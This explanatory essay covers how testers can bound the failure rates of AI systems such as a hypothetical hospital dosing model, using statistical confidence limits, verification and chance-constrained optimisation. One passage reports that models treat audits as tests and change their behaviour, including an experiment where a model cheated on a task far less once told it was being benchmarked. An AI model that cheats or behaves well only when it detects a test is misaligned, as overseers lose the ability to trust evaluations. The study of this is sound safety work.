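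One reason to prefer a class is that it is defined by facts that affect the outcome. Ladkin imagines a healthy 60-year-old man about to take two steps forward and asks how likely he is to die while taking them. On the parapet of a 50-storey building, the probability is close to 100%. At a tram stop, it depends on how often a tram is too close to stop, and in his own garden it is roughly the chance of a sudden heart attack or something similar. The original question had no informative answer because it left out facts that affect the outcome. A hospital could likewise separate patients by age and kidney function, which affect how the body handles many drugs, and ignore the day of the week they were born.

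Which failure rate to use also depends on the decision. An administrator comparing two dose models for the whole hospital needs the overall rate. A paediatrician deciding whether to follow a recommendation needs the rate for children, and the rate for young children with impaired kidneys would be even more useful.

Narrowing the classes has no natural stopping point, because enough detail eventually singles out one patient, whom the hospital cannot test in advance. The most defensible compromise is to use the narrowest classes that doctors can recognise before giving a dose and that contain enough tested patients for a reliable estimate. The hospital can then apply its tolerance to each class separately. If it applies a 1% tolerance only to the total, the model passes even though children, who are 5% of patients, suffer 30% of the harm. Whether that is acceptable is an ethical question.

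### Sampling inside the system

A dose model built on a language model has a source of chance that would remain even if the hospital had only one patient. For a given patient x, let q(x) be the probability that the system's random draws produce a harmful dose. In a deterministic system q(x) is always 0 or 1, but with sampling it can be anything in between. The failure rate is the average of q(x) over the input distribution:

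p(θ) = E[q(X)]

Ladkin's 2015 paper shows how to fit such a system into the urn model. If a program has one random step, the part before that step is deterministic, and so is the part after it once the step's result is known. Each input therefore leads to a distribution of outputs. Ladkin warns that the analysis becomes impractical with many random steps because the combinations of results multiply. A language model takes a random step for every fragment of text it generates, so a tester would estimate q(x) by submitting the same record many times.

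Two systems with the same failure rate can distribute harm very differently. Suppose a deterministic dose model and one that samples its doses each have a failure rate of 1%, and every patient receives a new recommendation each month for a year, with no change in their record or safe limit. The deterministic model gives harmful doses to the same 1% of patients every month. The sampling model has q(x) = 1% for every patient, so if its draws are independent, about 11% of patients receive at least one harmful dose during the year (1 − 0.99^12). On average, both models give the same total number of harmful doses. Running the sampling model five times and taking the middle dose would prevent most of its failures, but this wouldn't help the deterministic model because it would give the same dose each time.

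If the hospital fixes the seed behind these draws, the system becomes deterministic again. If the seed varies, it is in effect another input, though one unrelated to the patient.

### Inputs that are not random draws

Microsoft Excel 97 contains a hidden flight simulator that opens when the user enters a particular cell range and then an odd series of keystrokes. Anyone who knows the sequence can open it on the first try, but it would practically never open by accident during ordinary work. Daniels and Tudor warn that a malicious actor could plant a harmful feature with a similar trigger, and that the software might then work normally for years. Ladkin replies that the usual models already cover such triggers if they occur randomly in use, but concedes that there are difficulties if they do not.

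That concession applies to any adversary who chooses inputs. Suppose the drug is an opioid, and a patient who wants more of it has learned that overstating his weight raises the dose. The hospital can't use a 0.1% failure rate for honest records to predict what he will achieve. It needs to know whether any false record he could submit would produce a harmful dose, and for a deterministic model the answer is yes or no. Internal sampling gives some protection, because even his best choice of record may succeed only sometimes. But if each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and he can make a thousand independent attempts, he has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

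The hospital could assign probabilities to what such people will try. These would be credences about human behaviour, and they could become outdated as soon as one patient told another what worked. Alternatively, the hospital could require a low failure rate under every input distribution in a specified set, as some versions of chance-constrained optimisation do.

The patients can change even without an adversary. Littlewood describes predictions of reliability as "sophisticated forms of extrapolation", which work only if future use resembles the use that engineers observed. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where the change in conditions from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software's behaviour.

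A hospital can sometimes work out how a shift in its patients will affect the failure rate. If the share of children rises from 5% to 30%, and the model's rates for children and adults stay the same, its overall failure rate becomes 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 0.74%, or about 2.3%. This calculation works only when the hospital knows the rate in each group and the new members of each group resemble the old ones. More generally, if no group's probability changes by more than d, the failure rate cannot change by more than d, because the patients whom the model harms are themselves a group. This guarantee is weak when the failure rate is small, since a shift of three percentage points could raise a 1% rate to 4%.

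Inputs can also depend on earlier outputs. A patient's next blood test reflects the last dose, and an overdose that damages the kidneys may lower the safe limit for the next one, so recommendations for the same patient are not independent. Ladkin's advice to define the trial suggests treating a patient's whole course of treatment as one trial, which fails if any dose in it is harmful. Courses for different patients may be close to independent. This makes the sample smaller, since 10,000 doses given in courses of 20 make only 500 trials. It also does not help if the feedback runs between patients. For instance, doctors who come to trust the model may start using it for harder cases, so that the model's own performance changes the input distribution.

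Tests of a trained model can also mislead if the model behaves differently when its input contains signs of a test. Like the GPS signal in the radar, these signs are an input that testers may not know about. They are worse in one respect, because they can be present throughout testing and absent throughout use, so a larger sample of test cases would not correct the error.

This problem affects current systems. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it published a system card, a document that describes a model's safety tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the card's finding that in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 36%. These judgements come from an investigator with tools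 for examining the model's internal workings and a judge who scored the evidence. According to cheema, Anthropic acknowledges that such awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but gives little or no estimate of how much it changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Without that estimate, nobody can convert a failure rate from the audit into a rate for ordinary use. At one extreme, the awareness might have made no difference to safety; at the other, it might have prevented a failure in every one of those transcripts, and the audit would then understate the failure rate in the same situations by 43 percentage points. The awareness may also be more common than 43%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness might be more prevalent than the company believed.

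A small experiment measured the effect directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating on a task. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice told the model at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

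The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. An explicit announcement is also a much stronger signal than most tests contain. But a tester who had seen only the 7% would have underestimated the rate without the line by a factor of almost five. Each rate is correct for its own input distribution. A test result would carry over to ordinary use if the model had what cheema calls evaluation invariance, meaning that it behaves the same way whether or not it identifies the situation as a test. Otherwise, testers have to make their tests indistinguishable from ordinary use or measure failures in ordinary use.

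### From a rate per query to a risk per deployment

A failure rate that seems small for one patient can make harm almost certain over the life of a system. Over n independent queries, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001:

| Number of queries | Expected failures | Probability of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

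A hospital that wanted a 95% chance of getting through 10,000 queries without a failure would need a failure rate of about one in 195,000.

The figures in the last column are correct only if failures are independent, but those in the middle column hold either way. Suppose the 10,000 queries come from 1,000 patients, and doctors submit each patient's unchanged record to a deterministic model ten times. There are only 1,000 independent outcomes, so the probability of at least one failure is 63%. The expected number of failures is still ten, because each affected patient receives ten harmful doses. If all 10,000 queries could only fail together, as the pharmacist expected of any fault in the model, the chance of no harm would be 99.9%.

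The same failure rate can be acceptable in one place and alarming in another because the number of queries differs. Sizewell B's protection software was allowed to fail once in a thousand demands. If a reactor makes one demand a year, that is about a 4% chance of at least one failure in 40 years, and Sizewell B also had a separate hard-wired system. At the same rate, a hospital that asks for 10,000 dose recommendations a month would give about ten patients a month a harmful dose.

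## What testing a finished system establishes about its failure rate

The hospital doesn't know the dose model's failure rate, but it can test the model. After the developers fix θ, the hospital draws n new patients at random from those it treats. The model recommends a dose for each patient, and the hospital compares it with the patient's safe limit, which specialists work out separately. No patient receives the model's dose. Because θ is already fixed when the hospital draws the sample, p(θ) is a constant, and only the choice of patients is random.

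### A test with no failures

Under the Bernoulli model, a system with failure rate p gets through n tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. If its failure rate is actually above ε, that probability is below (1 − ε)^n. The hospital can limit its risk of being fooled to δ by choosing n and ε so that

(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ

For a given n, the smallest ε that satisfies this is 1 − δ^(1/n). With n = 3,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.0998%, so after 3,000 failure-free queries the hospital can state, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the limit at roughly 3/n for 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

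A stricter limit on the failure rate increases the number of patients needed much more than a higher confidence level does. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% takes 299 patients with no failures, and showing that it is at most 0.1% takes 2,995. Raising the confidence to 99% for the 0.1% limit increases the number only to 4,603.

The formula holds only if the tests meet the Bernoulli model's conditions. Submitting one patient's record 3,000 times would not meet them, even for a dosing model that samples its doses, because that measures q(x) for a single patient. The test patients must also come from the input distribution, and the dosing model must behave as it would in ordinary use. A model that can detect tests may behave differently during them.

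### A test with some failures

In 1934 Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published a method that works for any number of failures. Suppose the model fails on k of the n patients. The upper limit, p_U, is the failure rate at which a result this good or better would have probability δ:

Σ C(n, i) × p_U^i × (1 − p_U)^(n−i) = δ, summing over i = 0, 1, …, k

Each term is the probability of exactly i failures, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose the i patients on whom the system fails. When k = 0, only the first term remains and the equation becomes (1 − p_U)^n = δ, as before. The limit falls below the true rate only when the sample contains so few failures that the probability of seeing that many or fewer was below δ. So whatever the true rate is, the limit falls below it in at most a fraction δ of samples.

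| Failures among 3,000 patients | Observed rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |

A model with three failures has an observed failure rate of exactly 0.1%, but the hospital can't claim that the true rate is at most 0.1%. To claim that with three failures, the hospital would need about 7,750 patients.

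Researchers who also want a lower limit have to divide δ between the two limits. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this two-sided version, which would raise the upper limit for a failure-free test of 3,000 from 0.10% to 0.12%. The paper also plots how the interval changes as a language model produces more answers, and the interval jumps whenever a harmful answer appears. A tester who used such a plot to decide when to stop would lose the guarantee, because the formula assumes that the tester fixed n in advance.

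### What the 95% means once the result is in

Suppose the hospital's test finds no failures, and the hospital states that p(θ) is below 0.1%. That statement is either true or false, so Neyman would not give it a probability of 95%. He took the 95% to mean that a statistician who always follows the method will, in the long run, make true statements at least 95% of the time, even if every test concerns a different model.

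The hospital still doesn't know how much to trust the one statement it has. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Confidence Intervals* that an interval can deserve much more or much less trust than its confidence level suggests. They imagine rescuers who have one chance to drop a line to a hatch at the exact middle of a 10-metre submarine. The rescuers can't see the submarine, but two bubbles rise from it, each from a random point along its length. The stretch between the bubbles is a 50% confidence interval for the hatch's position, because half the time the bubbles come from opposite halves of the hull and so have the hatch between them.

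If the bubbles surface 6 metres apart, they must have come from opposite halves, since each half is only 5 metres long, so the hatch is certain to be in the interval. If they surface 1 metre apart, the hatch could be anywhere in a 9-metre stretch, because it is at most 5 metres from each bubble. The interval covers 1 metre of that stretch, and among all pairs of bubbles 1 metre apart, it contains the hatch only one time in nine. The rescuers can see how far apart the bubbles are, so it would be foolish for them to have 50% confidence in both cases. The narrowest intervals are the least likely to contain the hatch, even though they look the most precise.

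Frequentists have a good reply. The distance between the bubbles, d, has the same distribution wherever the hatch is, so d alone gives no information about the hatch's position, but it does indicate how informative the sample is. Ronald Fisher and David Cox argued that in such cases the relevant long run contains only samples as informative as the actual one. An interval that extends (5 − d/2)/2 metres on either side of the midpoint contains the hatch half the time for every value of d. It extends 2.25 metres each way when the bubbles are 1 metre apart and 1 metre each way when they are 6 metres apart. A Bayesian who began with no opinion about where the hatch was would choose the same interval.

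The example shows that the first procedure was bad, and a frequentist can agree. But its coverage was exactly the stated 50%, so nobody could have found the defect by checking its confidence level. There is also no general rule for deciding which features of a sample should define the long run.

The same thing can happen in a test of the dose model. Suppose a small hospital tests 60 patients without a failure and concludes, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 4.9%. Suppose also that the model harms every child and no adults, and that 5% of patients are children. The true rate is then 5%, so the conclusion is false. The model passes only if the sample contains no children, which happens 4.6% of the time, so the method is still wrong for at most 5% of samples, as guaranteed. But anyone who looked at the patients' ages would know that this was one of the bad samples. The frequentist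 remedy is to account for the sample's make-up, or to fix the numbers of children and adults before testing.

The confidence level is also not the share of approved models that are safe. Suppose that all of one developer's models have a failure rate of 0.15%. About one in 90 will get through 3,000 tests without a failure, and the hospital's claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1% will be false for every model that does. The other 89 will each fail at least once, which raises the upper limit to 0.16% or more, so the hospital's statements about them will be true. The method is therefore right about 99% of the developer's models, even though it is wrong about every one that passes. A hospital that knew the developer's record should trust a clean result less, but it would need a Bayesian calculation combining the record with the test result to work out how much less.

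### Choosing a model with the test that is meant to check it

Suppose the developers bring 100 finished versions of the model instead of one, and the hospital runs them all on the same 3,000 patients, intending to install a version that fails on none of them. Each version has a true failure rate of 0.15%. If their results are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one version passes. The hospital would then claim a failure rate below 0.1% for that version, although its true rate is still 0.15%. The bound doesn't hold because the hospital chose θ using the results on these patients instead of fixing it before the test.

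Models with similar training tend to fail on the same patients, which would make a lucky pass less likely than 67%, but the hospital has no guarantee of this. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen version again on new patients. The hospital can instead allow for having tested several candidates by dividing δ by their number. The chance that any candidate's limit is false is then at most δ, however their results are related. With 100 candidates and δ = 0.05, each gets 0.0005, and the limit after a failure-free test rises fairly modestly, from 0.10% to 0.25%.

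The hospital can make this correction only if it can list the candidates before it sees any results. In practice, developers often look at the failures, adjust the model and run the test again, so the old results influence which models they consider. In the extreme case, a program could pass the test every time by storing a safe dose for each of the 3,000 test patients, yet give everyone else a dangerous one.

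Reusing a test set sometimes does less damage than this suggests. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare models. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the best models on the old photographs were generally still the best on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the new photographs being slightly harder, not to years of reuse. This is limited reassurance for a hospital that wants to show a failure rate of 0.1%. A claim based on 3,000 patients can depend on two or three of them, and developers could easily fix those cases without fixing the underlying problem.

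### How rare a failure can testing rule out?

The figures in the operating-history table of IEC 61508 are essentially the zero-failure formula worked out for different safety levels. For equipment that acts only on demand, the strictest level requires a failure probability below one in 10,000. The table gives 30,000 failure-free demands for 95% confidence and 46,000 for 99%. For equipment that runs continuously, the strictest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and the table gives 300 million failure-free hours for 95% confidence and 460 million for 99%. Because 300 million hours is about 34,000 years, only a large fleet could accumulate that many.

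Engineers can feasibly test Sizewell B's protection software against its target of one failure per thousand demands, because this takes the same 3,000 failure-free trials as the dose model and they can simulate the demands. Testing against aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. Ten thousand copies running at once would still need 34 years, and if the developers changed the software during that time, the earlier hours might no longer count.

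Two papers from 1993 examined ways around this and found none that worked. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered models that predict future reliability from the pattern of faults found and fixed during debugging, but these also needed impossible amounts of testing. The paper then considered running several separately written programs and taking a vote. If three programs each failed independently once in a thousand runs, all three would fail together only once in a billion. But different programmers can make the same mistake, and confirming that joint failures are as rare as independence implies would take as much testing as engineers were trying to avoid.

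Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. Someone who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should expect, very roughly, an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. Good engineering practice, formal proofs and experience with similar products can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found no defensible way to support a claim about a billion hours with thousands of hours of evidence.

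Machine learning makes some of this testing faster. A hospital could run the dose model on a million stored records in little time, but it would still need to know the safe limit for each one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people query widely used language models billions of times a day. These models therefore also need very low failure rates. At a billion queries a day, three days of use would supply enough trials to demonstrate a rate of one in a billion if someone could check every answer, but users would be exposed to the risk during those three days.

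### Harmful answers to a single prompt

A tester can learn more from each computation by deliberately making failures more common. Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution and corrects for the difference. According to Nazeri and colleagues, Angell's team draws answers from deliberately unsafe versions of the language model. If the original model gives answer y to prompt x with probability π(y) and the unsafe version gives it with probability r(y), each harmful answer drawn from the unsafe version counts as π(y)/r(y) instead of 1. Suppose the original gives one particular harmful answer once in a million tries, and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each appearance then counts as two millionths, and the average over all draws is close to the correct one in a million after only a handful of draws.

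The result is an estimate of the failure rate without a guaranteed limit. If the original model can cause harm in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, the tester will probably miss it and won't be able to tell from the sample that anything is missing.

Nazeri and colleagues derive a bound that holds with certainty, but only for one prompt at a time. They fix the prompt and the model, so the only randomness is in the model's sampling, and they bound q(x) rather than the failure rate over all inputs. The possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds one token, a word or fragment of a word, and the model's parameters give the probability of every branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact probability of its text. An automatic check classifies each partial answer as harmful or harmless, and every continuation of a harmful partial answer also counts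 as harmful. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful paths found so far gives a lower bound on q(x). This bound has no confidence level because the method adds known probabilities instead of estimating them from a sample.

The tree is far too large to search completely, so Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers. The search then favours branches that push this activity in the harmful direction. If the comparison is a poor guide, the search finds less harm, and the bound is weaker but still correct.

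The main experiments tested small language models by requesting the ingredients of an explosive, and an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three acids. Other experiments concerned hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi and robbing a bank. Ordinary sampling and the tree search each had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower limit on the probability of harm was zero. Its upper limits ranged from about 4% to 28%, because 1,000 tokens produced only about a dozen to a hundred answers. The tree search usually found some harmful answers, and its highest lower limit was about 1.3 in a million. Many of its other lower limits were far smaller, and some were zero at the lowest-randomness setting.

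These bounds can show that a model is unacceptable but never that it is acceptable. Nazeri and colleagues conclude that the harmful answers they found mean the model cannot be certified as safe. That follows only if the tolerated probability of harm is zero or below the bound. A language model usually gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so finding a harmful answer with probability 10^−20 is unsurprising. For a useful upper bound, the search would have to confirm that answers making up nearly all of the probability are harmless, and that probability is usually spread over an enormous number of answers. The only upper limits in the experiments come from Clopper and Pearson's formula.

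### Verification under a stated input distribution

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) defines probabilistic verification as deciding whether a given network meets a specification with at least a required probability when its inputs follow a given distribution. Sampling answers this at some confidence level, while analytical methods can answer it with certainty because they use the network's parameters and a formula for the distribution.

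*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the space of possible inputs into boxes. For each box, an existing tool calculates limits on what the network can output anywhere inside it. The box is classed as safe if every output within those limits is safe, and as unsafe if every one is unsafe. The method divides the remaining boxes again, starting with the most probable. Because the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the probability of each box can be calculated exactly. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the network's probability of being safe, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound.

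The method was tested on networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 units. Under the stated distribution, one network was safe with a probability between 98.5% and 100%, a calculation that took 47 seconds. Another was safe with a probability between 92.3% and 97.2%, so it certainly fails at a rate of at least 2.8%, and this bound does not depend on luck in drawing a test sample. The limits are not very tight, though. For the first network, about 200 failure-free tests would have given the same 1.5% upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

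The number of boxes grows with the number of inputs. Li and colleagues left between 8% and 65% of the probability unclassified on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs. Wang and Tsiotras divide the problem by whether individual units in the network receive a positive or negative signal, rather than dividing the input space, because each unit's behaviour is simple once that sign is fixed. Their method did better than earlier ones on networks with many inputs, including small image classifiers.

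A hospital would have trouble using either method even if its model were small enough. It does not have a formula for the distribution of its patients, and a proof about Gaussian patients does not necessarily apply to real ones. It also cannot write each patient's safe limit into the specification. It could verify that the model rarely recommends more than 60 milligrams to patients with poor kidney function, but whether 60 milligrams is safe for them would remain a medical question.

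### Estimating rare failures from the parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants to estimate the probability of rare failures without having to observe one. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 specific ways at once. If researchers could find the internal feature responsible for each of the 20, and each feature was active for one input in a hundred, they might multiply these frequencies to estimate the probability of catastrophe as (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too small for any sampling programme to measure.

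The multiplication assumes that the features are independent, an assumption Butler and Finelli declined to make about separately written programs. If one underlying cause activates all 20 features together, the true probability could be close to one in a hundred. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) accept that such assumptions can fail. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes their bet that each time an assumption fails, some structure in the network explains why, and that an estimator could use this structure if someone pointed it out. They hope to find such structure by watching the network during training.

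ARC's early estimates did not beat importance sampling, and its best result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates, layer by layer, how a Gaussian input distribution changes as it passes through a simple network with random parameters. The method tracks the mean and spread of the signals, then increasingly fine departures from a Gaussian, without running the network on any input.

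The new method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. With that many samples, random sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for probabilities below one in 5,695. The new method kept its advantage down to probabilities almost 10,000 times lower than that.

However, the accuracy guarantee of Wu and colleagues is an average over randomly chosen parameters. It means that the estimate is good for most networks of this kind, but not necessarily for any particular θ, and training makes a network very unlike a random one. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that specific fine departures from a bell curve can matter much more in a trained network, so someone would have to specify which ones the method should track. ARC is a long way from being able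 to do this for a large model. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, January 2026) reported that the largest trained model ARC's researchers more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had failed to understand one with 432 parameters despite substantial effort.

Real inputs are a further difficulty, and ARC's approach to them would suit the hospital. Its researchers are willing to learn about the input distribution from samples because natural inputs have not been shaped to mislead testers, whereas training may have shaped a model to look good to them. The hospital would sample its patients to find out what they are like, then analyse θ itself to find out how often it would harm such patients. Behaving well only when it recognised a test would not make a model look safer in this analysis.

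ARC's general conjecture is that for any computation with a random input, some method of this kind can estimate the average output at least as well as sampling does. This conjecture is still open, but a stronger version, that some such method always does strictly better, is false. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) proves the improvement for several kinds of problem but also gives a counterexample to the general claim, found by an internal OpenAI model. That August, ARC's executive director wrote in *returning to arc* that the organisation had about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, including efficient explanations of trained models, before AI systems made its researchers' work obsolete.

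## Chance-constrained optimisation when the distribution is known

Testing measures the failure rate of a system that already exists. In chance-constrained optimisation, a planner sets the tolerance first and then looks for the best system whose failure rate stays within it. The method comes from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and scheduling. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, studied how to schedule the production of heating oil when the weather and customers' demand are uncertain. Enough oil for every conceivable winter could be ruinously expensive, so a planner might instead limit the probability of running short. The approach takes its name from a paper that Charnes and Cooper (1959) published the next year, *Chance-Constrained Programming*. In its standard form, the problem reads:

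minimise f(θ) over all θ in Θ, subject to Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

The planner chooses θ, which has cost f(θ). W is the part of the world the planner can't control, and g(θ, W) is positive when θ causes harm given W. For the dose model, W is the next patient, and g is the recommended dose minus that patient's safe limit. The probability on the left is 1 − p(θ), so the constraint requires θ to be in the safe set S.

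This constraint is meaningful for a single system, unlike Pr(θ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δ, because W varies even though θ is fixed. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, point out that the optimisation problem itself is deterministic. Once someone specifies the distribution of W, every candidate has a definite failure rate. But the user has to know that distribution, a difficulty that Thomas and colleagues stress.

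### A safety margin for the dose model

Suppose that the drug works best at the highest dose a patient can safely take, so the model aims for each patient's safe limit. Its error is the dose it calculates minus the limit. Across patients, this error has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 mg, so half of the patients would receive too much. The hospital therefore subtracts a margin of m milligrams from every dose. The model stays frozen, and m is the only thing left to choose. A larger margin makes the treatment less effective, so the hospital wants the smallest one that meets its tolerance of 5%:

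minimise m, subject to Pr(error ≤ m) ≥ 0.95

In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, so the answer is 1.645 × 2, or about 3.3 mg. Charnes and Cooper (1963) call a problem like this, with no random elements left, a "deterministic equivalent". Their *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* examines when one exists.

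Lowering the tolerance to 1% raises the margin to 4.7 mg, and lowering it to one in a million raises the margin to 9.5 mg. No margin would protect everyone, because a normal distribution has no upper limit. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) describes chance constraints as a compromise for such cases, where satisfying a requirement in every possible outcome would be too costly or impossible.

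The hospital used no test sample in this calculation, so the result has no confidence level. The failure rate is exactly 5% if the distribution is right. If the standard deviation is really 3 mg, the same margin leaves almost 14% of patients with a harmful dose.

### Several requirements at once

Now suppose the model recommends doses of two drugs, each with its own margin and the same distribution of errors. An individual constraint limits the probability of harm from one drug. A joint constraint, which Miller and Wagner (1965) studied in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, limits the probability that a patient receives a harmful dose of either drug. With margins of 3.3 mg, each drug harms 5% of patients. The share harmed by at least one drug is 5% if both drugs harm the same patients, 9.75% if the errors are independent, and 10% if no patient is harmed by both.

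The hospital can enforce a joint limit of 5% without knowing the overlap. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Allowing each drug 2.5% is therefore always enough, and raises each margin to 3.92 mg. If the errors are independent, this is only about a hundredth of a milligram more than necessary. If they are always equal, 3.3 mg would have been enough. The potential excess grows with the number of requirements. For twenty drugs, each margin would be 5.6 mg. The hospital can also divide the 5% unequally, since a larger margin may harm one treatment more than another, but Geng and Xie note that a good division is usually hard to find.

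### Why the safe set is often not convex

A set is convex if every point on the straight line between two of its members also belongs to it. Optimisation is much easier when the set of acceptable solutions and the cost function are both convex, because a solution that no small change can improve is then the best overall. The set of solutions that satisfy a chance constraint is often not convex.

Suppose 4% of patients need a 6 mg margin on drug A, a different 4% need a 6 mg margin on drug B, and everyone else is safe without any margin. The joint tolerance is 5%. A 6 mg margin on either drug alone is acceptable, because it leaves only 4% of patients exposed. But the point halfway between these two choices, 3 mg on each drug, protects neither group and harms 8% of patients.

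An optimiser has to compare the two acceptable solutions separately, and the result determines which group of patients is left unprotected. A hospital that finds this objectionable needs a separate tolerance for each group. The number of comparisons can also grow quickly. With forty such groups, each containing 1% of patients, there are 658,008 ways to choose the five that go without protection. Geng and Xie report that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method for solving every case is known, and that good approximations can be just as hard to find.

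Miller and Wagner had already found that, when the limits themselves are random, many practically important distributions violate the condition that most algorithms of the time required. András Prékopa, who developed much of the later theory, identified a large exception in logarithmically concave distributions, which roughly means those with one peak and thin tails. For these distributions, many common chance constraints give a convex set. Normal distributions are logarithmically concave, so the two-drug problem with normal errors is convex. The version with two sensitive groups is not convex, because the patients fall into separate clusters.

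Even a convex problem can be hard if nobody can calculate the failure rate. Often the only way to check a candidate is to simulate random worlds, and a small tolerance requires a very large number of them. Nemirovski and Shapiro call the combination of a convex set and an easily calculated probability a "rare commodity". The main example is a single linear constraint with normally distributed coefficients, and the dose margin is a simple case of this. A hospital can use these results to choose a margin, but they don't help with choosing the parameters of a neural network, because the network's output generally depends on them in a non-convex way.

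### Limiting how bad the failures are

The failure rate counts a dose as 1 if it is above the limit and 0 otherwise, however large the overdose. Nemirovski and Shapiro replace this abrupt step with a ramp. They choose a distance t and count each dose as

max(1 + g/t, 0)

A dose that is t or more below the limit counts as 0, a dose exactly at the limit as 1, and a dose t above it as 2. The ramp is never lower than the step, so if its average over all patients is at most ε, the failure rate is too. If g is convex in the planner's choice for every W, the new constraint is convex. The planner can choose t to make the constraint as loose as possible, and Nemirovski and Shapiro show that no other convex function of this kind gives a tighter bound.

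With the best t, the result is a constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev had proposed for this purpose. For a continuous distribution and a tolerance of 5%, CVaR is the average of g over the worst 5% of patients, and the constraint requires this average to be at most zero. In general,

CVaR(g) = min over τ of [τ + E[max(g − τ, 0)] / ε]

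For the dose model with one drug, the margin rises from 3.3 to 4.1 mg, and the failure rate falls to about 2%. The CVaR constraint is stricter than the original, so the hospital gives up some effectiveness but gains some control over the size of overdoses. Suppose one dosing system exceeds the limit by 1 mg for 4% of patients, another exceeds it by 50 mg for 4%, and both stay 10 mg below the limit for everyone else. Both systems meet a 5% chance constraint. The average over the worst 5% is −1.2 mg for the first system and 38 mg for the second, so only the first meets the CVaR constraint. Because this is still an average, enough doses below the limit could offset one very large overdose.

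In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) use a ramp of the same form in fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a language model to a new task. Fine-tuning can weaken safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Developers often limit the average damage, but Entesari and Fazlyab show that failures can still be frequent under such a limit. If the limit is 0.05 on some scale, for example, a quarter of the cases could suffer damage of 0.2 while the rest suffer none.

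Their constraint allows at most 5% of the examples in a safety dataset to degrade by more than 0.1. A degradation of 0.1 means the model has become about 10% less likely to give the approved reply. W is picked at random from the dataset's 5,000 examples. Its distribution is known exactly, but only because the constraint concerns these examples instead of the requests that users will send. The developers also train on the examples, so they would need different ones to test the finished model.

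In the main experiments, the ramp begins at zero degradation. The constraint then requires the average degradation to stay below 0.005, counting any improvement as zero. So an average can control a failure rate if it is strict enough and improvements on some examples can't compensate for damage to others. The method outperformed existing defences on three language models, even though half of the fine-tuning data was harmful. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that training estimates the constraint from small batches, and that the resulting noise can cause violations.

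### Distributions that are only partly known

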